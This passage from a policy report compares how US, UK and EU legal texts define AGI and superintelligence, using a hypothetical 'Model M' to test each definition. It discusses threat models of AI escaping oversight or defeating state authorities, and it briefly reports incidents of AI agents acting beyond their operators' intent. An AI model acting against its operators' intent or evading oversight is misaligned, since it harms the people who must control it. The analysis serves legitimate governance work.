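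The changes bear on the objection that the bill bans AGI under another name. The objection is right about the bill as summarized, because any system that counted as Competent AGI on DeepMind's grid would also match human performance across a broad range of tasks. Even M might have qualified, since someone could argue that mathematics, coding and cybersecurity are a broad range.

Under the full text, the answer depends on which definition of AGI the objector has in mind. A system that only equalled people would fall outside the ban. But a system that met the economic definition in OpenAI's Charter would probably also beat human cognitive performance in most domains, so it would count as superintelligence under Sanders and Casar's definition. Neither version specifies which humans to compare against. M may come close if they are typical adults, because a model with its strengths probably writes,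 translates and summarises better than most people, but it falls far short if they are the best specialists in each field.

The disempowerment description doesn't require the AI to be better than humans at most things, so it could cover the "Pandemic AI" that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, even if that system was unremarkable outside biology. In that respect, the bill targets dangerous systems better than a definition based on general ability would. But the description is hard to apply because nobody can test whether a model would succeed in destroying humanity. Evaluators can test lesser abilities, such as whether it designs a dangerous virus, and the decision would rest on inference from those results.

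The bill also prohibits those lesser abilities, which makes the objection about models already on sale a strong one. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, reports that the text covers "precursor" characteristics, meaning traits that "could lead to" superintelligence, and names six of them. Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one, and deployment inside a company counts. One is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. The criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

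M would almost certainly have a precursor characteristic. It outperforms most experts at cyber tasks, so the hacking characteristic alone is probably enough. It can also code and work for a day, which makes it useful for AI research. How useful it must be is less clear, because "automate" could mean doing some of the research or all of it. Developers already delegate a good deal of this research to AI. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* cites Anthropic's report that, as of August 2026, AI completed 26% of the company's internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. The evaluation group METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as in an earlier period, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Reason accepts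 that people could debate whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but notes that "automate" has no such qualifier.

Reason also quotes the sponsors' own press release, which describes today's models as able to automate research to build smarter AI. A court would interpret the statute, not the press release, but the sponsors would have little reason to object if it reached the same view. Whether the bill covers too much depends on what they want. Sanders and Casar want to stop the leading companies from continuing as they are, so they may have intended to cover those companies' current models. The title is still misleading, because a voter who supports a ban on superintelligence may not realise that the bill would also ban possession of a model whose most alarming ability is finding security flaws.

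The bill could also reach M through a compute threshold. According to Stan, the official section-by-section summary defines advanced AI systems as those trained with 10^25 or more operations, a tenth of the Hawley–Blumenthal figure. M used more than eleven times the 10^25 threshold. Work on such systems would pause at once, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell them. In Reason's account, the precursor ban has no comparable end point. If that account is right, the charter would mainly help companies whose models are large but have none of the six characteristics, and few models worth the cost of so much training would fit that description.

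The early summary sounds less strict. It says the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as unauthorized cyberattacks, and would reserve destruction for superintelligence itself. Under that approach, M could lose its hacking ability and stay in use. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and the summary also provides for a "corporate death penalty" for companies.

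Cappelletti thinks the bill is unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Casar has since suggested a shorter bill aimed only at recursive self-improvement, and he thinks it might attract some Republicans. What it covered would depend heavily on how he defined the term. According to Reason, the current bill uses the term once and doesn't define it. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, uses the term only for fully automated research with no human intervention. Its November 2026 *Technical primer* on AI research also explains that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. A ban that used the institute's definition would allow current practice, while one that repeated "automate or greatly accelerate" might prohibit it.

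### The UK bill: AI that can defeat the state

ControlAI, a British non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, defines it by what the AI could do to a government. With the Labour MP Alex Sobel, it proposed an amendment to the UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. In ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, superintelligence means AI that can escape human oversight, endanger national security on its own and "upend international stability". ControlAI suggested that this could be the first definition of superintelligence in law. The amendment would let the Secretary of State order data centres to shut down, as a last resort, during AI security and operational emergencies. Officials would be using the power in response to an emergency, however, and would have little reason to ask whether the AI could upend international stability.

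Sobel introduced a much more ambitious bill, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, in September 2026. ControlAI wrote it with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The May 2026 draft, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines an ASI system as one that "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities as they carry out their functions. Those authorities are the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police.

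The definition barely changed between the May draft and the version introduced in September. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes the introduced version in *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, and its operative words differ only in using "capability" instead of "capabilities". The firm's account of the bill also matches the draft's main features, which are control of precursors, new criminal offences and a duty on the government to seek an international ban. The details below come from the May draft.

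This definition does not refer to human intelligence. It would cover an AI with a poor memory that could disable the police, but not one that outperformed every human scientist and posed no threat to the state. For people concerned about loss of control, the ability to threaten the state is a better criterion than exam results. Sobel argued in an article for PoliticsHome that a superintelligent system would be "a threat actor in its own right", even to the country that built it.

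But the wording can also cover much weaker systems. The five verbs are alternatives, so the ability to circumvent an authority is enough, and even a burglar who avoids arrest circumvents the police. The draft doesn't make clear whether a system must be able to defeat all four authorities or only one. M could help a criminal gang, or act for one, in a ransomware attack that shut hospitals while the gang avoided arrest. A prosecutor could argue that this was serious damage to national security caused by an ability to circumvent the police. The developer would reply that Parliament meant a system able to overcome the state, which M is not. The developer's reading is more natural for a bill about superintelligence, but the text doesn't require it.

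There is also no safe way to test whether a system can defeat the armed forces. ControlAI's solution is to regulate three kinds of precursor, and nearly all of the practical duties come from those rules.

### How the UK bill's precursor rules work

Precursor resources are inputs to AI development, and the Home Secretary, the responsible minister, must specify computing power as one. The draft lets the Home Secretary designate major suppliers instead of setting a threshold in operations, such as 10^25. Those suppliers would have to keep a register of their customers, how much each one uses and, as far as they know, the purpose.

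Precursor skills are abilities that suggest an AI is getting closer to superintelligence. The Home Secretary must specify four of them: cyberattack, manipulation of people into harmful acts, acquisition of financial resources, and development of high-risk technology such as biological weapons. Each skill counts only if the AI can exercise it independently, meaning that any human involvement is nominal, is limited to supplying resources or carrying out the system's directions, or otherwise falls short of meaningful control.

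M very probably has the cyberattack skill, which the draft defines as the ability to gain unauthorised access to information systems independently. The draft sets no minimum difficulty, so a program that could guess a router's factory password might have the skill too. The offences depend on improvement, not on possessing the skill. An improvement is "material" if a person with relevant expertise would consider it a meaningful increase in the system's capacity. The Home Secretary may set test thresholds, but passing one counts only as evidence, so a developer whose system stays below them cannot be sure of its position.

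Clause 7 makes the link to superintelligence by making it an offence to engage intentionally in activities designed to develop an ASI system or to "facilitate the development" of one. Facilitation includes activities designed to produce a material improvement in a precursor skill. Suppose M's developer trains the next version in London to be better at breaking into networks, so that banks can find their own weaknesses. On the face of the draft, the developer commits the intentional offence, and it cannot defend itself by showing that it meant to produce benefits. The prosecution would not have to show that the new version is a superintelligence or is likely to become one. An individual could go to prison for life. A company could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and the court would have to order the forfeiture of the model's parameters and,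 normally, their destruction.

Developers who are not trying to improve a precursor skill can still be charged with recklessness. The prosecution must prove that there was a substantial risk of developing or facilitating an ASI system, and that the developer either failed to give the risk due consideration or went ahead when a reasonable person would not have. The draft makes the risk easy to prove by presuming it wherever someone's activities have led to a material improvement in a precursor skill, or have a material connection with one. General training in programming could cause such an improvement, because a model that writes better code may also find more security flaws.

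The presumption alone does not make the developer guilty, because the prosecution must still prove that the developer behaved unreasonably. The Home Secretary must prescribe precautions, such as filtering the training data and avoiding rewards for hacking, and breaking a relevant precaution is enough to establish recklessness unless there is evidence to the contrary. The draft does not include a similar exception for the presumption of risk, so it is unclear whether a developer could rebut that presumption by showing that its model was harmless. Together, the two rules could allow a prosecutor to establish an offence that carries a life sentence from a better hacking score and a breach of the data-filtering rules, without any direct evidence about superintelligence.

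Some provisions limit the draft's effect. The precautions must be proportionate to the risk, and before making them the Home Secretary must explain to Parliament how each is meant to work and why it goes no further than necessary. Individuals have a defence if they did not intend to take part in an offence, could not reasonably have known that they were doing so, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. The draft also creates a scheme for people to report accidental results without fear of prosecution.

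The third category is the precursor accelerant, a research aim that would make superintelligence significantly more likely or more feasible. The Home Secretary must specify automated AI research and development as one, and clause 14 makes intentionally pursuing it an offence, with the same penalties as for developing ASI. A developer can commit the offence without succeeding, because the draft defines automated AI research as the "objective" of enabling AI systems to carry out such research to a substantial extent while acting with "material autonomy".

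Material autonomy requires that the AI determine or materially influence the aims, designs or methods of the research, and that no person has specified or approved them "in advance of each material stage". Suppose a researcher approves a plan for M in the morning, and M spends the day choosing experiments, running them and changing its approach in response to the results. The approval covers the whole day if the day is one stage, but only the first part if each change of approach begins a new stage. The 26% of research that Anthropic's AI completed with only high-level supervision might therefore be lawful or criminal, depending on how a court counted stages. The AI Security Institute observes that people still judge which ideas and results to pursue. This doesn't resolve the question, because the draft requires approval beforehand and some of that judgment comes after the AI has done the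 work.

This is still a more careful test than "automate or greatly accelerate". A developer can stay within the law by having a person approve every significant step, though people could end up approving many steps too hastily. The same clause of the May draft has a more basic problem. Its definition of material autonomy refers to the research described in "subsection (3)", but that subsection contains the definition itself, and the research is described in subsection (2). Parliament could easily correct this, and would need to before anyone is imprisoned under the clause.

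If M existed before the law came into force, its developer could keep operating it, because the ban on deployment and operation applies only to ASI systems. Training its successor, however, could be a crime. The Home Secretary could also issue an emergency direction restricting M's use for up to six months at a time, even if the developer had broken no rule. This would require a reasonable belief that a precursor skill had reached, or was approaching, a level that posed a material risk to national security. Because this power does not depend on the definition of superintelligence, it would be the easiest part of the bill to apply to a dangerous model that did not meet the definition.

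### The UK government's position

The British government does not support the bill but is open to narrower measures on national security risks, according to Figueiredo's *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Sobel introduced the bill on 8 September under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets an MP outside the government make a short case for a new law, and Parliament set the second reading for 13 November. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) explains that Ten Minute Rule bills seldom become law without government backing and that MPs often use them to raise awareness.

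More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 11 September asking him to change his mind. Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026) reports that they also want him to use Britain's presidency of the G20 group of major economies to pursue an international agreement. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach.

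Ministers had earlier been cautious about the terms. In the November 2025 written answer *Artificial Intelligence*, Baroness Lloyd told the House of Lords that there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" about AGI and ASI but that the possibility of their development "must be taken seriously". Kanishka Narayan, then a junior technology minister, used the same words in a December 2025 answer and added that the AI Security Institute's job was to build an evidence base on the risks.

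The day before Sobel introduced his bill, Narayan, by then minister for AI, gave MPs more specific evidence in *Artificial intelligence update* (2026). He said that frontier models could be relied on for longer and longer cyber tasks, with the maximum length doubling every five months since the end of 2024, and that the newest models had improved much faster than that. He also described incidents over the summer in which AI agents did things their operators had not intended. The statement concerns "frontier AI", and the incidents involved systems that already existed. Officials can investigate what an agent did, or measure how long a task it can complete, without deciding whether it is AGI.

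The weakness of that approach is that the government can know about a dangerous system and lack the legal means to act. A House of Commons committee examined this problem in *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) and found that British law lacked, among other things, a "power to stop" and controls on how companies use AI internally. ControlAI's bill would provide both, though Parliament could create them without first defining superintelligence.

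### Section 1535 and the study of AGI

Section 1535 of the US defence act for fiscal 2026 is the only one of the four texts that is in force. It sets up a committee to study AGI for the American military and imposes no duties on AI companies.

The provision appears to derive from a Senate bill of July 2025. According to a summary by the legislative tracking service BillTrack50, that bill defined AGI as AI with the "potential" to equal or surpass human intelligence in most cognitive tasks, and distinguished it from narrow AI built for particular fields. The word "potential" makes this a very loose test. If lasting learning is essential to most cognitive tasks, M does not match people at them, but it might have the potential to do so after further training or with a better memory. The same might be true of almost any capable general model, and the definition sets no date by which the potential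 must be realised.

This would be a serious fault in a criminal statute, but it may be an advantage for a research committee, because members can examine models that are not yet AGI and consider what would happen if those models improved. They can also work with several definitions at once, which a court cannot do. Wrongly treating M as a step towards AGI would waste some of the committee's time, whereas the same mistake under the Sanders–Casar bill could send M's developers to prison.

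The July 2025 bill required the committee to report to the congressional defence committees by 31 January 2027, in an unclassified document with an optional classified annex, and set the committee's requirements to expire at the end of that year. The report, the committee's main product, is therefore still to come. It could influence later law more than section 1535 itself, since Congress may borrow whatever working definition the committee finds useful, including for purposes the committee did not intend.

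### The four texts compared

Vague phrases tend to narrow a conjunctive definition, because a developer can escape it by disputing any one condition. The Hawley–Blumenthal definition would therefore be hard to enforce if any duty depended on it. In a disjunctive definition, a prosecutor can choose whichever condition is easiest to prove, so vague phrases tend to widen it. This is a particular concern with the Sanders–Casar bill, where any one of six precursor characteristics is enough.

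None of the texts appoints a body to declare a system AGI or ASI before duties begin. The table lists who would apply the definition in practice. For section 1535, it uses the wording of the July 2025 bill.

| Text | Test | Comparison group | Who decides | Legal status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (S. 2938) | Conjunctive: autonomy, performance and self-modification | Humans, unspecified | Secretary of Energy studies and advises; Congress decides what follows | In a Senate committee |
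| Sanders–Casar bill | Disjunctive: exceeds humans in most domains, or could destroy or disempower humanity | Humans, unspecified; humanity as a whole | New Department of AI; courts in criminal cases | Introduced in September 2026; not passed |
| UK Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill | Mixed: serious damage to security, through any of five ways of defeating the authorities | Armed forces, government, intelligence services and police | Courts; Home Secretary for precursor rules and emergency directions | Private member's bill without government support |
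| Section 1535 | Single condition: potential to match or exceed humans on most cognitive tasks | Human intelligence, unspecified | The committee, for its own study | In force |

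## The US order that renamed AI "super intelligence"

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, which makes "Super Intelligence" the federal government's name for AI in general. Sanders and Casar had introduced their bill to ban superintelligence six days earlier. The order instructs federal agencies but does not amend any statute or place duties on AI developers. Its effect is on vocabulary, since the government's name for all AI is now almost the same as the term legislators in Washington and London were already using for a dangerous future technology.

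Walker (2026) reports in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"* that Trump had announced the change a week earlier, on the day he addressed the United Nations General Assembly. He then asked his followers on Truth Social, his social network, to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, "super intelligence" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes, and the order cites no other consultation.

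### Which documents change

Agencies must now use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in official correspondence, public communications, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory material. The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that the instruction is not retroactive and applies to the "maximum extent permitted by law". Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording unless Congress or an agency later changes it. Earlier presidential actions also keep their wording, which is why Trump's June order on frontier models is still titled *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) in the Federal Register.

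Both terms can therefore appear in the same file. If the Department of Energy publishes new guidance on an old research grant, the guidance has to use "SI", while the grant and the statute that funds it still use "AI". Under the order's definition, the two terms mean the same thing.

### The definition clause

The order defines Super Intelligence as the "technologies and systems encompassed by the term 'artificial intelligence'" in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the United States Code. That section covers machine-based systems that can, for objectives set by humans, "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". The definition doesn't compare the systems with people or require any level of ability.

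A streaming company might use a program that can only rank films, which it does by comparing a subscriber's viewing history with those of similar subscribers. The company gives the program an objective, such as getting people to watch more, and its recommendations change what appears on the subscriber's screen. This makes the program AI under the statute and therefore Super Intelligence under the order.

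The Sanders–Casar bill uses "Artificial Superintelligence" for something far rarer. The table applies both definitions to the film program, Model M and an imaginary system that beats the best experts in every field.

| System | "Super Intelligence" under the order | "Artificial Superintelligence" under the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Film recommendation program | Yes | No |
| Model M | Yes | Probably not, though the bill's precursor rules would very likely cover it |
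| System better than the best experts in every field | Yes | Yes |

If the bill became law, a court would apply the bill's own definition, so the order would not expose a streaming company to criminal penalties. The order is more likely to affect how a court reads a document that leaves the term undefined. Suppose a bank lends money to an AI company on condition that the company does not "develop superintelligence". The bank presumably means the third row of the table. If a court looked for the word's ordinary meaning, the company could now point to federal websites that use nearly the same word for all three rows. The bank would probably still win, since a promise not to develop any AI makes no sense for an AI company, but it would have to argue for a meaning that used to be obvious.

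Spelling does not reliably show which meaning a writer intends. The order uses two capitalised words, while the technology industry usually writes one, as Giella (2026) points out in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. But that headline uses the single word for Trump's term, and Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, used two words for the older meaning when he referred to models that have reached "the high bar of super intelligence".

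### The proposal due in November

The borrowed definition may be temporary. The order gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to submit proposed legislation. According to the privacy lawyer Dickey in *AI by any other name?*, the proposal must address a federal definition of SI, possible changes to statutory references to AI, and any further executive action that may be appropriate. No proposed text had appeared in public by 6 December, though Kratsios may have submitted one privately. Giella was still giving the borrowed definition as the order's meaning on that date.

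Wiley expects the proposal to build on Kratsios's 23 September speech to the UN Security Council. He said SI offers opportunities for growth, science and national competitiveness, and argued against new international governance structures that could constrain innovation. He also described American work on model testing, cybersecurity and law enforcement. These policy priorities don't supply a criterion for deciding which systems are SI. Wiley says a new definition could affect laws including the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, the CHIPS and Science Act, and the legislation that authorises federal AI research and standards work.

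If the proposal keeps the present meaning and changes only the label, it will be consistent with the order, and the film program will be Super Intelligence by statute. If it reserves SI for systems above some level of ability, the term will distinguish those systems from other AI, but agencies will need a name for everything below that level, because the order directs them to stop using "artificial intelligence". They would also need a test for whether a system is above the level.

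The first approach, having Congress replace "artificial intelligence" throughout federal law, would produce some odd drafting. Sanders and Casar's summary defines Artificial Superintelligence as "an artificial intelligence system" with certain capabilities, so a ban on superintelligence would have to describe it as a type of Super Intelligence.

Congress would have to enact any statutory definition. Lieu has said he can "guarantee" that from 2027 Congress will call AI "SI" only when referring to a frontier language model that is close to superintelligence or has reached it.

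### The administration's reasons

The order states that AI's old name no longer fits because frontier systems "do much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence" and help people do what was previously impossible in science, medicine and other fields. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the new term as a replacement for "artificial intelligence" and, according to Stanciuc, criticises the old term for implying that the tools merely copy human thinking. John McCarthy had used "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 proposal for a research workshop at Dartmouth College. At the UN, Trump argued that "artificial" makes the technology sound fake.

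Goertzel, like the administration, disliked the word "artificial". The order's reasons concern frontier systems, but its definition covers all AI, including film recommenders, which do little more than automate one discrete task. The reasons would support a new name for the most capable models, with "AI" kept for the field as a whole.

Guy Zidkia, chief executive of mylo AI, defended the term to Giella as an acknowledgement of where the technology is already heading. That is a reason to expect superintelligence later, but a rather weak reason to use the word now. Stanciuc reports that six technology executives, including Brockman and Huang, signed a page headed "Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence" that Trump posted online. Their signatures don't show what they thought of the definition. Trump also signed an industry accord that day.

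### Whether the word can still mark a higher level

In *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI They Cannot Access*, Bello (2026) objects that the order applies "superintelligence" to all AI, when governments may need the word to single out more capable systems for closer checks. Bello says the order adopts a bigger word without, so far, expanding what it means. The new name also suggests that AI has already reached the highest level, whereas Bello says that present systems fall short of superintelligence in its established sense.

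The order's supporters could reply that other words can mark the line, and that the administration already uses one. *Trump Signs 'Super Intelligence' EO, Industry Accord* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the accord Trump signed with the order concerns safety controls for "frontier" models. Bello's article gives another example, a Finnish–Norwegian call for an institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", which signatories from 29 countries and the European Commission have backed. Such an institution could work without the word "superintelligence" if its members agreed on the thresholds and could measure them.

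This reply is mostly right about legal duties. Even in the bills against superintelligence, most of the practical duties depend on other tests, which the order does not change. A regulator who wants closer checks on systems like Model M can require them without using the disputed word.

The reply is less convincing for public debate, where people rarely see the definitions. The White House has promoted a "super intelligence" competition for children. A parent who knows the term from that competition could easily mistake a proposal to ban superintelligence for a proposal to ban AI. Supporters of a ban would first have to explain that they mean something else, and opponents might choose not to correct the confusion. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* says more generally that definitions and framings can affect policy agendas and how enforceable a legal framework is.

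In early December, Trump praised the new term as more accurate, then added that the technology "might be too super" at times and that people had to be a little careful with it. He needed the extra word "too" to describe the AI that worries people because he had already applied "super" to all AI.

### Two vocabularies in the United States

Agencies quickly began to change their wording. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops voluntary standards and risk-management frameworks for AI, said it was working to adopt the new term in its communications. *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) reports that a department cable told staff to use the term in emails, speeches, websites and official titles, but to leave legal language and historical records unchanged. New bodies also use the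 term in their names. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) describes one whose members include the vice president and the treasury secretary.

Giella found that officials had mostly complied but that the results were uneven. The State Department describes Pax Silica, an initiative on the AI supply chain, as a flagship effort on Super Intelligence, then uses "AI" four times on the same page. When the Department of Energy announced awards to advance Super Intelligence for science, half of the 12 Office of Science projects it listed had "AI" in their names, including "AI-extended Interfacial Separations" (AXIS).

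Lawyers are less concerned about those pages, whose meaning readers can work out, than about documents that create obligations. Dickey expects organisations to see "SI" in federal material while state laws, contracts, internal policies and vendor questionnaires continue to use "AI". The two terms may refer to the same systems in some settings, but not in every legal or operational one. Wiley adds international industry standards and company compliance programmes to the list, and expects "SI" to appear in federal solicitations, the documents in which agencies invite companies to bid for work.

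Suppose a solicitation asks bidders to list every SI system they use, without defining the term. A company that uses both Model M and a simple program for sorting job applications might list only M, because only M seems remotely superintelligent. Under the order's definition, the company should list both. Replacing "AI" with "SI" throughout its own policies would also be a mistake, because a state law that applies to the company may define AI differently from section 9401(3). Keeping "AI" in the policies and recording which definition each outside document uses would be safer. Agencies could prevent most of these problems by citing section 9401(3) whenever they write "SI".

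The day after Trump signed his order, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to continue using "artificial intelligence", "notwithstanding any rebranded or different terminology used by the federal government". A company that sells to both governments will therefore have to work with both names, even for the same product.

### Pressure on other governments

The administration also wants other countries to adopt the term. Bello links to a Reuters report of 15 October that the US Treasury was pushing its partners to rename AI. Two days later, the chair of the International Monetary Fund's steering committee issued a statement that referred to "advanced intelligence technologies" rather than "AI" or "super intelligence".

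The phrase is a diplomatic compromise that avoids choosing between "artificial" and "super". It would be a poor basis for a rule, because "advanced" suggests a minimum level of capability that the phrase doesn't specify. A reader can't tell whether it includes the film program, which counts as SI in Washington, or only systems more like M.

An agreement with binding obligations would need more precision than a statement about the world economy. If a British minister proposed the international ban that the UK bill calls for and did not define "superintelligence", the proposal would cover all AI under the US government's definition. American officials would surely realise that the minister meant something narrower, but negotiators would have to write the narrower definition into the text, and the bills in Washington and London already define the term differently.

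## How the European Union classifies general-purpose AI models

The European Union regulates the most capable AI models without using the terms AGI or superintelligence. Its AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, sorts them into general-purpose AI (GPAI) models and GPAI models with systemic risk. According to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, the Act regulates these models by their capabilities. In practice, a developer usually determines its model's category by estimating how much computation it used in training. It has to argue about capabilities only if it thinks the estimate puts the model in the wrong category.

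### The definition and the 10^23 criterion

Article 3(63) of the Act defines a GPAI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can become part of a variety of other systems. The full definition, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, doesn't list the tasks, set a minimum score or compare the model with people, so two careful developers could reach different conclusions about the same model.

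The European Commission, which enforces these rules, tried to solve this problem in its July 2025 *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*. It decided that a precise list of capabilities was not feasible and chose an "indicative criterion" instead. A model meets this criterion if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate either language, including computer code and speech, or images or video from text. The Commission gives language special weight because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason to an extent that no other kind of output allows.

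The Commission's compute threshold is based on a recital, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the Act. The recital suggests that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general. The Commission estimated the training compute of eight models of roughly that size, got results between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, and settled on 10^23. The threshold matches the recital only loosely. One of the eight models has 3.8 billion parameters but falls below the threshold because it was trained on relatively little text. Another has only 600 million parameters but exceeds it because it was trained on 36 trillion tokens.

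The Commission recognizes that the criterion can misclassify models in either direction. A speech-to-text model trained with 10^24 FLOP generates language and uses ten times the threshold, but it is not a GPAI model if it can only transcribe. The same applies to a model that composes songs with lyrics and does little else. A model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP is still a GPAI model if it is general.

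The hard cases therefore depend on how general a model is, and the guidelines don't specify how general is enough. If the transcription model could also translate recordings, summarise them and answer questions about them, its developer would again have to interpret "wide range" without a way to count tasks. Most developers will never face this difficulty, because it is usually obvious that a large language model is general and that a specialised model isn't.

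Model M clearly qualifies as a general-purpose AI model. It generates text and code, and its training used more than a thousand times the threshold amount of compute. Its known strengths are in three fields, but a language model that can program for a whole day can almost certainly do many other things competently. Its poor lasting memory prevents it from being AGI under the Hendrycks battery but doesn't affect its classification under the EU rules.

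The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, so a developer that ignores them takes a considerable risk.

### How to calculate training compute

For many large language models, a simple formula gives a good approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The factor of 6 is used because each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when training corrects the model. For M's initial training, or pretraining, this gives 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Including reinforcement learning, M's total is 1.16 × 10^26 FLOP.

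The Commission offers this formula for "dense" models, which use every parameter to process every token. The 400 billion parameters counted for M are its active ones. If M has others that are not used for a given token, its developer should leave them out of the calculation, because the aim is to count the operations that the computers performed.

A developer can also estimate training compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds of use, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed achieved in training. One of the Commission's examples uses NVIDIA's H100 chip, which has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, and assumes that training achieves half of that. At that rate, 30,000 chips would need about 90 days to train M.

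Deciding which computation to count takes more judgment than adding it up. Developers must generally include all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 training examples privately and keeps the best 10, it must count the computation for all 100. It may leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of separate models that only score the model's answers. It may also leave out exploratory research, even if its engineers used the findings to train the model more efficiently.

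The Commission accepts estimates that are, in the provider's best judgment, accurate to within 30%. This margin hardly matters for M, which is far above both EU thresholds, but it could affect how a model close to a threshold is classified. A developer that reported 9 × 10^24 FLOP could have met the accuracy standard even if it actually used 1.17 × 10^25, which is enough for the systemic-risk tier.

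### The systemic-risk tier

A GPAI model belongs in the upper tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced GPAI models, or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The tier concerns large-scale risks from such capabilities, including harm to public health, security or fundamental rights. The Commission also lists loss of control over the model, the danger that the British and American superintelligence bills mainly address.

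Under Article 51, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. M's training used almost twelve times that amount.

The provider, usually the company that develops the model and puts it on the market, must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that the model will cross it. Companies allocate computing power long before a big training run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the run begins and to notify it then if the estimate is above the threshold. M's developer would have had to report an estimate of 1.2 × 10^26, and the method used to reach it, before M existed to be tested. A developer whose estimate is below the threshold must still track its compute in case the plan changes.

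A provider can argue in its notification that its model is an exception. It might submit actual or forecast benchmark results to show that the model will be well behind the leading models. The provider has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. Safety measures are not a valid argument. If M's developer added a filter that blocked requests for help with cyberattacks, the filter would count towards its work on reducing the risk, but M would stay in the upper tier. The Commission must hear the provider before it rejects the arguments, and must give reasons.

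M's developer would probably lose. M outperforms most experts at cyber tasks, and the Commission takes into account how far a model exceeds the threshold. The developer could point to M's weak memory, but M is compared with other advanced models, which have much the same weakness.

The tier differs from a definition of AGI mainly because it compares models with other models, and the Commission expects the standard to rise as they improve. A company that notified the Commission in 2029 of a new model with exactly M's abilities might persuade it that the model was no longer among the most advanced, even though the model would be just as good as M at breaking into networks. This has some merit, because by then officials would know more about such models, and banks and hospitals would have had time to improve their defences. But a rule meant to catch dangerous abilities would not normally relax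 because a competitor had built a more dangerous model. The tier can also cover models that fall far short of human ability in many respects, which is another reason it is no substitute for a definition of AGI.

The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific advisory panel. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, which according to Prighter's *Annex XIII* include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the amount of training computation, and the kinds of input and output the model handles. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page also lists the number of business and individual users and the model's autonomy, scalability and access to tools. Autonomy and access to tools are the criteria closest to what people mean by AGI. But the list sets no weights or thresholds, so the Commission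 has a good deal of discretion.

A provider can request a reassessment of such a designation after six months, but only for reasons that have arisen since the decision. *Article 52*, available on the European Commission's website, sets out this procedure and requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, subject to trade secret protection. A provider that fails to notify the Commission when required can face designation and a fine.

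### What each tier requires

The European Commission summarises the duties in its answers to common questions. In the table, "Exempt if open" refers to models that a provider releases under a free and open-source licence, with public parameters and at no charge.

| Duty | GPAI model | GPAI model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes; exempt if open | Yes |
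| Give information to companies that build on the model | Yes; exempt if open | Yes |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based elsewhere | Yes; exempt if open | Yes |
| Have a copyright policy | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes |
| Notify the Commission | No | Yes |
| Evaluate the model, including adversarial testing | No | Yes |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | No | Yes |
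| Report serious incidents | No | Yes |
| Protect the model and its hardware against attack | No | Yes |

M's developer has all ten duties, though the third applies only if the developer is based outside the EU. Publishing M's parameters would not remove any of them.

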